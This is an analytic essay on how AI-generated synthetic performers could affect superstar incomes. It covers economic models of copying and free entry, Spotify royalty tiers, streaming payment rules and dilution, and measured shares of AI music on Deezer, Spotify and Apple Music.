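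**Wages when employers can copy the best worker.** In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson considers an extreme case of cheap copying, in which computer emulations of particular human brains, or "ems", can do any work the original people could. An employer who needs a lawyer can use a copy of the best one, since it costs no more to run than a copy of the tenth-best. As long as the work is worth more than the computer hardware, somebody will pay for another copy, so the number of copies grows until the wage falls close to the cost of the hardware. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be within about four times that cost by the time companies had scanned 1,000 people to compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

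The argument depends on competition among the 1,000 people. A single excellent worker who controlled all her own copies could keep them scarce and expensive, but not if the next-best worker were nearly as good and also willing to be copied. In his Overcoming Bias post *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson tried to estimate what the best worker could keep. The five richest people in the world were each about 10 per cent richer than the next, and if ems' incomes followed the same pattern, the best em could take roughly one extra hour of leisure a day. In another of his examples, the best group of copies can take 20 extra minutes of leisure a day and the second-best none. If the two groups agree on wages while still competing with the third, they can take 30 and 10 minutes respectively.

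Two rival groups of workers might find such an agreement hard to keep, but a firm that owns the two best synthetic performers does not need one.

Readers of Overcoming Bias doubted that ems could keep even this much. One argued that a copy facing deletion would accept any wage that paid for its hardware, so copies of the same worker would undercut each other down to that level. Hanson replied that somebody has to pay for training and marketing, so each group of copies would require its members by contract to hand over part of their wages, and groups without such contracts would go bankrupt. Most of this dispute disappears with synthetic performers, because software does not look for work for itself. The owner decides how many copies to run and what to charge, provided that nobody steals the software. But Hanson's point about training and marketing still applies, since an owner whose fees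 cover only computing will not recover the cost of creating the persona.

In Hanson's result, wages are about equal across individual copies but very unequal across "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original human. Just 1,000 clans earn most of the wages. He also concludes that owning copies as slaves would bring little profit, because competition would leave their wages barely above the cost of running them.

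This last conclusion should hold for synthetic performers that customers treat as interchangeable, such as the voice in a training video or the singer on background music. It is less convincing for a persona with a following. An employer does not care which em does the accounts, but a longtime follower of Lil Miquela cannot get the same thing from an unfamiliar persona with equally good graphics. Adler's theory explains why such an audience would resist a cheaper rival, and so why the owner could still charge above cost. Demand also differs, because copies of an accountant can each work for a different company, while copies of a singer compete for the same audience's time.

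The outlook in this line of argument is worse for human workers, because they need food and housing instead of hardware. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* offers a guess of one in three for the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. That guess covers work in general, and a performer whose audience wants a human being has some protection from falling wages.

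**Free entry.** Limited evenings are the starting point of Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*. The paper is about people who build software with AI, but the mathematics applies equally well to performers. It assumes that anyone may enter the market by paying a fixed cost *k*, that each hour of attention brings in *p* dollars, and that all the entrants are equally good. New ones keep arriving as long as there is a profit to make. They stop when the average entrant's attention, multiplied by *p*, just covers *k*. So in equilibrium

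average attention per entrant = *k* ÷ *p*.

The size of the audience does not appear in this formula. In the earlier example, a million listeners have two free hours each. Suppose a performer earns 5 cents for every hour of listening and costs $10,000 an evening to put on. It needs 200,000 hours to break even, so there is room for ten performers. If AI cuts the cost to $10, a performer needs only 200 hours, and 10,000 of them will enter. Doubling the number of listeners would bring in another 10,000 performers and leave the average at 200 hours. Total revenue in the original market is $100,000 an evening however many performers there are, and in both cases their costs use up all of it.

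Catovic uses this result to answer people who expect AI assistants to rescue creators by finding them audiences. Better discovery might increase total attention, but new entrants would absorb the increase.

A single owner would launch far fewer products than competing producers would. In one of Catovic's numerical examples, each unit of attention is worth one dollar and each product costs one dollar. Under free entry, producers keep adding products until there are 9,900 and nobody makes a profit. The paper's formula for the number that maximises the producers' combined profit gives only 900. A firm that controlled the whole market would therefore launch 900 products and keep $8,100 of the $10,000 that the attention is worth as profit. Whether cheap production destroys the rent or transfers it to an owner depends on who is free to enter.

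The formula gives an average for equally good entrants, so it does not mean that stars earn nothing. When entrants differ in quality, only the one that barely covers its costs is limited to *k* ÷ *p*, and a much better one can keep a large rent.

Catovic's extended model lets quality differ and makes popular products attract more attention. A parameter α, unrelated to the Pareto exponent, sets the strength of this popularity effect. Once the market settles, the effect is the same as making people more sensitive to quality by a factor of 1/(1 − α). In the illustrative market with three performers, an α of 0.5 would raise the exponent from 20 to 40. The leader's share would then be 85 per cent instead of 65 before imitation, and 17 per cent instead of 12 after the ten imitators arrived, so popularity would give the leader little protection against them.

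But this calculation assumes that imitators start with some audience. Under Catovic's rule, a product that starts with no attention never gets any, because the rule multiplies its quality by its existing popularity. The simulations give every product the same initial attention, so this problem doesn't arise. A real imitator has to find or buy its first listeners. Cheap AI production does not reduce that part of *k*, which may be far larger than the cost of generating the performer when the popularity effect is strong.

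Catovic also simulates a market of 1,000 products. The top 1 per cent hold 4.8 per cent of attention when α is 0, and 18.3 per cent when it is 0.5. These figures don't match the paper's formulas, which give roughly 9 and 37 per cent. The same problem affects a second simulation, which matches download figures for Apple's App Store with an α of about 0.6. Attention does become more concentrated as α rises, but the paper's estimate of how much is unreliable. In the App Store figures themselves, the top 1 per cent of publishers account for about 70 per cent of downloads, even though anyone can publish and copies cost nothing.

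### A different performance for each listener

When a synthetic performer sings a different song to each listener, joint consumption is only partial, because generating each song takes additional computing. The owner still spreads the cost of creating and promoting the persona over all listeners, and most of Rosen's advantage of scale probably survives, though the advantage is smaller than for a recording.

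Performances tailored to each listener also make it harder to say who is best. Suppose that jazz fans rate the leading performer in a market at 1.10, a jazz specialist at 1.15 and a third performer at 1.00. With the same exponent of 20 as before, the specialist gets 68 per cent of these fans and the leader 28. The specialist has this advantage because the leader cannot suit every taste. If the leader can now perform jazz for these fans, and they come to rate the leader at 1.15 as well, the two performers get about 49 per cent each. A firm might equally use the technology to create a separate persona for each taste. Concentration among personas would then fall, but the same owner would collect the money.

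Adler's theory suggests that this strategy has a drawback, since fans have less to discuss if each has heard different songs. Owners can reduce the problem by keeping some things the same for every fan, such as a character with a public history and a few songs that everybody knows, and personalising only the rest.

The owner can also charge fans different prices. If ten devoted fans would each pay $20 and ninety casual fans would each pay $2, a single price of either $2 or $20 brings in $200. By selling the devoted fans something made for them, the owner can collect up to $380. Human stars already do this with expensive seats and private appearances, but their time is limited. A synthetic star doesn't have that limit, so its income could grow faster than its audience.

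### Do existing stars gain, or newcomers?

The Economist (2023) made the boldest forecast in favour of the stars in *The dawn of the omnistar*, predicting that AI would make the biggest celebrities even bigger by letting them be "in all markets, in all formats, at all times". Dubbing software would let them speak every language in their own voice, and digital doubles would let them act in films together without meeting. The magazine expected mid-ranking artists to suffer, as they had from earlier technologies.

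The magazine's best example is ABBA Voyage, a London show in which digital avatars of the Swedish group perform its songs. One million people saw it in its first year, and *AI did it my way* puts its takings at a reported $2 million a week, while the group's four members stayed at home. The avatars freed them from the limit on a star's time, and they kept whatever claim on the income their contracts gave them. In the illustrative market, the omnistar is a leader who owns her imitators. The Hollywood actors who went on strike in 2023 feared much the same technology, but owned by the studios.

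The second part of The Economist's argument does not depend on copying. The more there is to choose from, the harder it is to choose, so people rely on recommendations, which tend to lead them to what is already popular. The Music Lab experiments support this, since visitors who could see other people's downloads concentrated their own downloads on fewer songs.

The magazine's market figures are mixed. In America the number of films released each year more than doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the five biggest films' share of the box office nearly doubled, to a quarter. On Spotify the number of artists earning at least $10 million a year grew by 425 per cent between 2017 and 2022, compared with 155 per cent for those earning at least $1,000. These counts also rise when the whole market grows, so they are weaker evidence of concentration than the film figures. But the ten bestselling authors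 in Britain kept a steady 2 to 3 per cent of book sales for a decade, despite a flood of self-published books. All these figures come from a period when newcomers could publish cheaply but could not easily produce a near-copy of a star, so they are a better guide to the effects of amateurs entering a market than to those of imitators.

*AI did it my way* also presents the opposite case, in which AI helps ordinary performers more than gifted ones and so reduces the star's lead. Brynjolfsson and others found that a chatbot made novice customer-support workers 35 per cent more productive but hardly helped experienced ones. If something similar happens to singers, Rosen's and Adler's theories both give reasons to doubt that the gap in income would shrink in proportion. In Rosen's theory even a small remaining lead can attract most of the audience, and in Adler's the audience may not follow talent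 at all. A smaller lead would still limit what a star could charge.

In *The economics of superstars*, a newspaper column named after Rosen's paper, the economist Paul Ormerod thinks the debate gives AI too much importance. He argues that the arts are inherently unequal, that technology is not the driving force and that AI is "just one more challenge" for them. Taylor Swift became a billionaire while most people in music earned less than the national average, and Rosen had explained this kind of inequality years before the internet mattered.

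Ormerod is right that the inequality is old, but he explains Swift's fortune by arguing that market structure and technology magnify small differences in quality, which makes technology part of the cause. Koenig's television study also counts against him, because entertainers' top incomes rose when local filming arrived and fell back when it ended. Most importantly for synthetic performers, Ormerod discusses how unequally people in the arts share the income, not whether they receive it. Their incomes could stay as unequal as they are now while most of the money moved from singers to firms.

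Some models leave more room for small creators. Zhang concludes that generative AI both concentrates attention on the top performers and expands the "long tail" of niche work by making production cheaper and more varied. Both can happen if the middle shrinks, as The Economist also expects. However, Zhang mostly assumes these effects instead of deriving them. In the model, attention becomes more concentrated when people respond more strongly to quality, but the model doesn't explain why AI would make them do so.

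The model also has a gloomier implication for human creators. Zhang assumes that the supply of AI work becomes unlimited once the price covers its tiny cost, and concludes that the market has no equilibrium. A simpler reading is that the price falls to that cost. In Zhang's supply equation, only people willing to create for almost nothing would then continue. There could be many of them, and niche culture might flourish, but they would not make a living from their work.

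Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, argues that AI cannot replace people completely. If it did, nobody would be paid to create, so the models would have nothing new to learn from and their work would become stale, which would make it worthwhile for people to create again. This resembles an old argument about stock markets, that prices can reflect the facts about companies only if somebody has a reason to research them. Li assumes that generative models only recombine what people have already made, which is too strong an assumption for current systems. A weaker version of the argument is more plausible, because a model still needs some source of information about recent events. But nothing in the argument requires that source to be a singer rather than a reporter, a camera or listeners' own conversations with the synthetic performer.

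## How are streaming incomes distributed, and how do payment rules shape them?

Music streaming already works much as other markets might once synthetic performers are common. Anyone can upload a song for very little money, one recording serves every listener, and millions of performers compete for the same listening time. The data on streaming are also unusually good because Spotify, the largest service, publishes how many artists' music generated royalties above various thresholds each year. Spotify pays these royalties to whoever holds the rights to an artist's recordings and songs.

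### Spotify's royalty tiers

Spotify says it paid rights holders $3.3 billion in 2017. It put the total for 2025 at more than $11 billion (Spotify, 2026). The counts of artists come from Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026).

| Royalties above | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2025 | Exponent up to the next tier, 2017 | Exponent up to the next tier, 2025 |
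|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| $1 million | 460 | 1,540 | 1.66 | 1.28 |
| $10 million | 10 | 80 | – | – |

The last two columns are Pareto exponents, so a lower figure means more inequality. Each income threshold is ten times the one below it, so each exponent is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the numbers of artists who passed two neighbouring thresholds. In 2025, for example, 5.88 times as many artists passed $10,000 as passed $100,000, which gives an exponent of 0.77.

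The exponent rises with income, so no single value fits the whole market. Of the artists who passed $1,000 in 2025, 27 per cent also passed $10,000, but of those who passed $1 million, only 5 per cent passed $10 million. Relative inequality is therefore greater among modest earners than among stars. If incomes between the tiers follow the exponents in the table, the 1,540 artists above $1 million still brought in about half of the $11 billion, and the 13,800 above $100,000 brought in about three-quarters.

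Bad Bunny, the most-streamed artist of 2026, had more than 19.5 billion streams in Spotify's annual count, according to IBTimes UK's *Spotify Says 788 Million People Listened in 2026* (2026). That is about 25 streams for every listener on the service.

The only large change since 2017 is the fall in the top exponent from 1.66 to 1.28. This suggests a sharp rise in inequality among the stars, though rounding accounts for some of the fall. If Spotify rounds to the nearest ten, the 2017 count of 10 artists could have been anywhere from 5 to 15, which would put that year's exponent between about 1.5 and 2.0.

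The growth of the royalty pool matters more. An artist who made $10 million in 2025 had about the same share of the pool as one who made $3 million in 2017. The range from $1 million to $10 million in 2025 is therefore comparable to the range from $300,000 to $3 million in 2017. Interpolating between the tiers in that 2017 range gives an exponent of roughly 1.1 or 1.2. On this fairer comparison, inequality among the stars has fallen slightly, or at least has not risen.

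### Growth by tier and growth by rank

The number of artists earning above $10 million grew by 700 per cent between 2017 and 2025, while the numbers above each threshold from $1,000 to $1 million grew by 220 to 250 per cent. From these counts alone, superstars appear to have gained most.

Spotify prefers to follow a fixed place in the ranking. The 100,000th-highest-earning artist brought in about $350 in 2015 and more than $7,300 in 2025, a twentyfold increase, according to Spotify's *The Takeaways*. Over the past five years that artist's royalties grew more than three times as fast as those of the 10th-ranked artist. (Some accounts apply this comparison to the whole decade, but the company's own text limits it to five years.)

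Both sets of figures can be right, because a count above a fixed threshold also depends on how many artists were just below it. Suppose everybody's royalties triple. Where the exponent is 0.6, the number of artists above a given threshold roughly doubles (3^0.6 ≈ 1.9). Where it is 1.6, the number rises almost sixfold (3^1.6 ≈ 5.8). The top tiers will therefore grow fastest even if each artist's share of royalties stays the same.

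Comparing the same ranks in both years avoids the problem. The 2017 figures below are interpolated from the tiers.

| Rank | Royalties in 2017 (estimated) | Royalties in 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | $3.7 million | $10 million | 2.7 times |
| 1,540th | $290,000 | $1 million | 3.5 times |
| 13,800th | $21,000 | $100,000 | 4.9 times |
| 81,100th | $1,200 | $10,000 | 8.2 times |

The method seems accurate enough. It estimates $32,000 for the 10,000th artist of 2017, and the true figure was $34,000, according to Spotify's *Your Questions, Answered* (2025).

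The royalty pool grew about 3.3 times, so the 80th artist's share fell while the shares of the lower ranks rose. If everyone's royalties had grown as fast as the pool, about 110 artists would have passed $10 million in 2025 instead of 80, and about 48,000 would have passed $10,000 instead of 81,100. Television shrank the middle of the entertainment profession, but no similar effect is visible in these streaming figures.

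These are ranks, though, and different people may hold them each year. As more people upload music, the top 100,000 also become a smaller share of the total. Rising income at the 100,000th place benefits whoever reaches it, but it is weak evidence of a typical newcomer's chances.

*Louder & Clearer 2026* (Infinite Catalog, 2026) reaches a much gloomier conclusion from the same tiers. Infinite Catalog, which sells royalty software to independent labels, estimates that artists earning above $1 million took 49.6 per cent of the money in 2025, up 3.5 percentage points from 2022. The 2025 share agrees with the rough calculation above. The rise is less convincing, because the pool grew by about 22 per cent in those three years and carried more artists past $1 million. Artists earning between $1 million and $1.22 million held about 3 per cent of the pool in 2025. If every artist's royalties had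 grown at the same rate as the pool, these artists would all have been below $1 million in 2022, and their crossing the threshold would account for most of the rise.

Infinite Catalog also finds that average royalties per artist fell from $37,657 to $36,280. It calculates this average by dividing the whole royalty pool by the number of artists earning more than $1,000, so each artist who newly passes $1,000 lowers the average without reducing other artists' royalties.

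Streaming also appears less concentrated among top artists than album sales were in the CD era. The top 50 artists accounted for nearly 25 per cent of American album sales at the CD's peak but only 13 per cent of American streams on Spotify in 2024. Some of that difference arises because sales figures counted an album only when it was bought, while streaming figures count every play, including plays of old songs.

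### What the figures leave out

Spotify knows what it paid for an artist's music but not what the artist received, because it pays labels, distributors and publishers and does not see their contracts with performers. A singer whose label keeps most of the royalties is in the same tier as one who released an equally popular record herself. The totals also include publishing royalties, which go to songwriters and their publishers, so a singer who performs other people's songs has no claim on that part.

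The figures also exclude other platforms, concerts and merchandise. Spotify accounts for about 30 per cent of the world's recorded-music revenue, up from less than 15 per cent in 2017, according to Spotify's *The Payouts*. An artist's total income from recordings is therefore likely to be about three times the figure shown, but it has grown more slowly than income from Spotify. If Spotify's payments grew 3.3-fold while its market share at least doubled, the whole market grew by at most about two-thirds.

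The share of artists who reach a given amount also depends on whom we count. About 13 million people have uploaded at least one track, and only 0.6 per cent of them passed $10,000 in 2025. Spotify thinks this is the wrong comparison, since nearly 8 million of the 13 million have released fewer than ten songs. It estimates that 250,000 artists are professionals or trying to become so, which would mean that almost a third passed $10,000.

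According to Music Business Worldwide, Spotify chose the 250,000 figure as a number between two counts. About 288,000 artists have released at least ten songs and average at least 10,000 monthly listeners, and 218,000 listed a live or virtual event during the year. The first count includes only people who already have an audience. It excludes someone who has written songs full-time for five years and has 500 listeners, and leaving such people out makes a musical career look safer than it is.

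### A check from Germany

*Vergütung im deutschen Markt für Musikstreaming* (Costas and Vonderau, 2025), a study funded by the German federal government, used data on about 5.4 million artists from a market research company rather than from Spotify. In 2023, more than 75 per cent of streaming revenue went to 0.1 per cent of the artists, and 68 per cent of the artists brought in less than one euro each.

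Spotify's figures give a very similar result. About 0.1% of its 13 million uploaders, or roughly 13,000 people, brought in more than $100,000 each, and together they accounted for about three-quarters of the money. The two sources cover different populations, so the close match is partly luck, but it makes a serious error in either source less likely.

Costas and Vonderau asked musicians what they earned, though they too had no data on contracts. Among those who answered, average streaming income in 2023 was €5,494, while half received around €250 or less. Concerts made up 34 per cent of their music income and streaming 14 per cent. The survey reached musicians largely through trade associations and probably missed many hobbyists, so its figures are likely higher than the incomes of uploaders in general.

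More than twice as many musicians had revenue above Germany's basic tax-free allowance in 2023 as in 2002, and the study does not describe the CD era as a golden age for musicians.

### Two ways to divide a subscription

Most services use pro-rata payment. Spotify puts roughly two-thirds of its music revenue into a royalty pool. Each month it divides each country's pool according to each rights holder's share of all streams there, so there is no fixed price per stream. In 2024 an artist with one in every million streams worldwide generated about $10,000.

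The main alternative is user-centric payment, in which the service divides each subscriber's money among the artists that subscriber played. Suppose Anna and Ben each pay $15 a month, of which $10 goes to royalties. Anna plays a pop star 900 times, and Ben plays a jazz trio 100 times. The star has 90 per cent of the streams, so under pro-rata payment the star receives $18 of the $20, including $8 of Ben's money, and the trio receives $2. Under user-centric payment, each act receives $10.

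The star benefits here because her fan listens more, not because she is famous. If Ben played the trio 900 times and Anna played the star 100 times, switching to user-centric payment would raise the star's income from $2 to $10. Whether the switch would reduce the superstar effect therefore depends on whether heavy listeners prefer stars.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2025), in *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms*, show that choosing between pro-rata and user-centric payment involves a conflict of principles. Pro-rata payment gives every play the same effect on an artist's score, whoever the listener is, while user-centric payment gives every subscriber the same total effect on the scores. They prove that no method can satisfy both principles if it also meets two modest conditions: artists whom nobody plays get nothing, and the scores from two separate groups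 of listeners add up when the groups are combined.

There is little evidence on how much money the switch would move. Spotify cites research by France's National Music Centre, which found that artists outside the top 10,000 would gain at most a few euros a year on average. Infinite Catalog, which wants the switch, cites a 2018 study in which it would cut the income share of the top 0.4 per cent of tracks from 10 per cent to 5.6 per cent. These findings can be reconciled. The difference of 4.4 percentage points would be about $480 million of Spotify's 2025 pool, but only $37 each if divided equally among 13 million uploaders. The switch could therefore matter to some stars while barely changing most musicians' incomes.

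Three-quarters of the musicians in the German survey preferred user-centric payment. Costas and Vonderau could not calculate its effects because they had no data on individual listeners. The French streaming service Deezer wants to be technically able to switch by the end of 2027, and its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, considers the model fairer overall (Schlinger, 2026, *Deezer-CEO will bis Ende 2027 auf User Centric umstellen können*). Spotify says that it would switch if artists and rights holders wanted it to, but that it cannot do so alone.

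User-centric payment would also make fake listening much less profitable. Suppose a $15 monthly subscription puts $10 into the pool and a typical subscriber plays 1,000 tracks a month, so that each play is worth a cent. A fraudster who used software to play his own tracks 20,000 times a month from one account would collect almost $200 under pro-rata payment. Under user-centric payment, he would collect at most the $10 his account put into the pool.

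*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) defends the pro-rata rule on this point. Each fake stream dilutes the value of all streams, including the fraudster's own, so at some point another fake stream costs more than it earns. This limit is weak while the fraud is small. When a fraudster's fake streams equal 1 per cent of genuine ones, the next is still worth 98 per cent as much as the first.

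### Minimum-stream thresholds

Since 2024 a track on Spotify has needed at least 1,000 streams in the past year to earn recording royalties. Tracks that fall short account for about 0.5 per cent of streams, and the royalties they would have earned go to eligible tracks. Spotify argues that tracks below the threshold had earned an average of only two cents a month, which often never reached the uploader because distributors set minimum withdrawals and banks charge fees.

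CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, objected that superstars and major rights holders would gain most from the rule. This is correct in dollars, since an extra 0.5 per cent is worth $50 to an artist earning $10,000 and $50,000 to one earning $10 million. But everyone above the threshold gains in roughly the same proportion, so the rule hardly changes how unequal their incomes are.

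A threshold can also exclude artists whom some listeners value. In an example from Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, two subscribers each play the same obscure artist 400 times and nobody else. The artist falls below the threshold and earns nothing, and if she leaves, the service may lose both subscribers. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero suggest applying the threshold to each listener instead, so that the service ignores an artist's streams only from listeners who hardly play her.

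The threshold matters more for the owner of many synthetic performers. A firm with 10,000 tracks that each get 900 plays a year receives no recording royalties for its 9 million streams, while a singer whose one song gets 9 million plays is paid for all of them. The rule therefore discourages flooding a service with tracks that hardly anyone plays, but not making a few hundred moderately popular ones.

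Deezer's "artist-centric" system, introduced in 2023, gives double weight to streams of artists with more than 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners. It also favours tracks that people actively choose over those an algorithm selects, and counts at most 1,000 streams per user. This cap moves pro-rata payment some way towards the user-centric rule, because a heavy listener's streams above the limit don't affect how the money is divided.

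### Dilution

When new tracks enter a service with pro-rata payment, they take money from every other track. Suppose the pool is *P* and existing tracks have *T* streams in total. An artist with *t* of them receives *P* × *t*/*T*. New tracks then add *N* streams, which gives them a share *s* = *N*/(*T* + *N*) of the new total. If the pool stays the same, the artist now receives

*P* × *t*/(*T* + *N*) = (1 − *s*) × *P* × *t*/*T*.

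Everyone else therefore loses a fraction *s* of their income. If the new tracks win 10 per cent of streams, an artist earning $10,000 drops to $9,000 and one earning $10 million drops to $9 million. The number of new tracks does not appear in the formula, so uploading a million songs that nobody plays does not reduce human performers' income.

Dilution does not change the Pareto exponents or the relative incomes of existing artists, so a study of inequality among human performers would not detect it. Based on the 2025 tiers, a 10 per cent loss in each artist's income would put about 6,000 artists below $10,000.

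Who bears the loss depends on the payment rule. Suppose Anna still plays the star 900 times but also leaves synthetic background music running while she works, adding 1,000 streams, and Ben's habits do not change.

| | Star | Jazz trio | Synthetic music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata, before | $18.00 | $2.00 | – |
| Pro-rata, after | $9.00 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| User-centric, before | $10.00 | $10.00 | – |
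| User-centric, after | $4.74 | $10.00 | $5.26 |

The trio loses half its income under pro-rata payment, even though its only listener has never played a synthetic track. The star bears the entire loss under user-centric payment. User-centric payment would therefore protect performers whose fans want only human music, but not those whose fans like both.

The formula assumes that the new streams add to the old ones or replace everyone's in equal proportion. A near-copy of one singer would reduce that singer's income by much more than *s* and the others' by less. The formula also assumes a fixed pool. If the new tracks bring in extra subscribers, existing performers break even when the pool grows by *s*/(1 − *s*), or about 11 per cent when *s* is 10 per cent. Spotify's pool grew by a little over 10 per cent in 2025, so new tracks that took a tenth of all streams within a year would cancel roughly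 a year's growth for existing performers.

The service influences *s* through its recommendations. Tobias Holzmüller, managing director of the German collecting society GEMA, sees strong signs that services favour music that costs them less or to which they own the rights, according to heise online's *Streaming study*. He offers no figures, and outsiders cannot inspect the algorithms, but services do have a financial incentive to favour their own music. Suppose a service keeps a third of its revenue and also owns synthetic performers that draw 10 per cent of its streams. Its total share would rise to 40 per cent, and the share left for everyone else would fall from 67 per cent to 60.

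## How large an audience have synthetic performers won?

Dilution depends on synthetic music's share of streams, and the number of uploads is a poor guide to that share. On three large services, AI generates between a third and a half of new songs, but genuine listening to them is probably well below 1 per cent of the total. Figures for actors, presenters and influencers are less complete, and many come from firms that sell the technology.

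### Many songs, few listeners

Deezer identifies AI-generated music with software that detects faint traces music generators leave in the sound. When it started counting in January 2025, roughly 10 per cent of daily uploads were AI-generated, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) reports nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These tracks attract only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

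If 85 per cent of the streams are fake, genuine listening accounts for between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams on the service. This estimate applies a fraud rate from 2025 to listening in 2026, and the true rate may be lower because the reported figure is "up to" 85 per cent. If half the streams were fake, genuine listening would account for 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

Most fraudulent streams are of music not made by AI. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that 8 per cent of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudulent streams of AI tracks made up at most 2.6 per cent of all streams, or about a third of the fraudulent ones.

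Deezer's figures may understate demand elsewhere, because it keeps AI tracks out of its playlists and automatic recommendations. The company gives this as the reason for the tracks' low share. People who arrive from other services have had more chance to come across AI music. Deezer (2026) reports that of the more than 53,000 such people who joined in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists.

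Synthetic music could have reached most of these listeners while taking up very little of their time, because most people's playlists hold many songs. Suppose each newcomer brings 200 songs, and every song has the same small chance of being AI-generated. A chance of 0.42 per cent is enough for 57 per cent of newcomers to have at least one AI-generated song (0.9958²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.43). If each brings only 50, the chance would have to be 1.7 per cent. The average share of AI-generated songs would be higher if some people collect them in large numbers.

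Apple Music and Spotify show a similar gap between uploads and listening.

| Service | AI share of new tracks | AI share of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, 2026 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% of streams, most of them probably fake |
| Apple Music, April 2026 | More than a third | Below 0.5% |
| Spotify | Just over 40% (November 2025) | About 0.3% of royalties (January–May 2026) |

The Apple figures come from an interview with Oliver Schusser, a vice president at Apple, described in AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. The Spotify figures come from *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (2026), by Wu, Passananti and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Chicago. They started with a leaked catalogue of Spotify's music, searched Deezer for the songs released since January 2024, found 77 per cent of them, and copied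 Deezer's labels. They then estimated royalties from each song's play count.

By this estimate, AI music earned about $13.4 million on Spotify in the first five months of 2026. The method assigns every play the same value and cannot distinguish fake plays from real ones. It also misses most songs released after early November 2025, so the true share may be higher than 0.3 per cent.

Over those five months, 92.7 per cent of AI songs had a negligible number of plays, compared with 67.5 per cent of human-made songs. AI music made up 5.1 per cent of the catalogue but only 1.2 per cent of the songs in the main network of Spotify's recommendations. Wu and colleagues read this as a sign that listeners prefer human music. However, recommendations also lead people to play songs, so the low share may partly cause AI music's small audience.

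### New hits and the cost of making them

AI music's share of all streams also understates its success among new releases, because the total includes decades of older songs. Wu and colleagues counted "hits", defined as songs with at least 6,000 plays a month, worth about $200 a year. AI acts released 8,475 hits in the last month of their data, while human musicians were releasing about 72,000 a month in late 2025. By these figures, AI acts released roughly one in ten new hits, although some of the plays may have been fake. If AI acts keep up that rate and their songs hold an audience as well as human musicians' songs do, their share of royalties will rise as the songs accumulate.

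AI tracks made up 5.1 per cent of the catalogue, or about 9 million tracks, so $13.4 million comes to roughly $1.50 each in five months. Someone who uses a full subscription to the music generator Suno can make and distribute 6,000 songs a year for about two cents each, so people have a clear reason to keep uploading. AI music is still far from the point at which, in Catovic's model, new producers stop arriving.

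The average is a poor guide to what an act can earn by releasing many songs. Only 2.7 per cent of AI acts release more than 30 songs a month, and by late 2025 they accounted for over half of new AI music but only about a fifth of its hits. In January 2026 most of these acts earned nothing, and those that released the most songs were not generally the highest earners.

Few of the distributors that pass independent musicians' work to streaming services stop AI music. Wu and colleagues made AI songs and sent eight to each of 11 distributors. Five of the distributors forbid AI music, but four of those five approved all eight songs.

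Listeners also seem less attached to AI acts than to human ones. Wu and colleagues compared the songs each act released before and after its first big hit. The later songs typically had 16 times as many daily plays as the earlier ones for human musicians, and five times as many for AI acts. This fits Adler's idea that fans invest in knowing a performer. But the study defines a big hit as a song in the top 1 per cent of its own category, and the top AI songs have far fewer plays than the top human ones. A smaller hit would bring a smaller boost even if listeners felt the same about both kinds of act.

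All these shares omit songs that the software fails to recognise. Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in every thousand. Wu and colleagues agree that detectors of this type are the most accurate, but found that compressing a song or shifting its pitch easily defeats these detectors. People who want to pass off AI music as their own have the most reason to alter songs in these ways, so the missing songs may include some of the more popular ones.

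### Labels, filters and recommendations

Streaming services now have separate rules for synthetic music, and those rules are becoming stricter. Deezer has labelled it since June 2025. In July 2026 the company said it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and any that nobody had played for six months. Before the end of 2026 it plans to add a switch that removes AI music from a user's search results.

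Spotify waited longer, until September 2026, to begin putting an "AI Persona" badge on profiles that appear to belong to a human artist but don't. It leaves these profiles out of its recommendations by default. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, reports that Spotify had already removed more than 50 million AI slop and spam tracks from recommendations in a year, on other grounds. That year partly overlaps the period for which Wu and colleagues estimated royalties, so Spotify's figures do not show what people would hear on a service that treated all songs alike.

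Deezer's software examines the sound of a song, while Spotify says its badge is about "the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). A real woman who releases fully generated songs under her own name and face would get Deezer's label but not Spotify's badge. An invented singer whose songs were played by human musicians could get the badge but not the label.

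Apple asks labels and distributors to declare their use of AI, and uses its own software to check. Billboard, which compiles the main American charts, uses Deezer's detector to identify AI songs.

Mistakes can harm human musicians, who would lose their recommendations. Deezer says it wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks as AI-generated. If it receives about 90,000 human-made tracks a day, it makes fewer than nine such mistakes a day. However, Deezer labels whole albums, so one mistake can affect several songs.

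These rules matter more than the price of a Suno subscription, because recommendations are the cheapest way for a new act to find its first listeners. Without recommendations, an AI act needs advertising, a following on another platform or luck. The services could also change the rules, especially if they came to own synthetic performers, and the current figures would then be a poor guide to the size of the audience.

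### The most successful music acts

Two companies have estimated what the best-known AI acts earn. Neither had royalty statements, so both multiplied public play counts by a standard rate. SeatPick, a ticket-search site, looked at 20 AI acts with more than 20,000 monthly listeners and counted the Spotify streams of their 2025 releases up to 13 October, according to Digital Journal. Its figures work out at about 0.27 pence a stream. Blow Records ranked first, although it had released its first track only in June 2025. Xania Monet, an R&B persona whose lyrics are by the Mississippi poet Telisha Jones, ranked third with estimated earnings of £50,021, according to MusicRadar's *Meet the AI 'artist' that's earning four times the average wage*.

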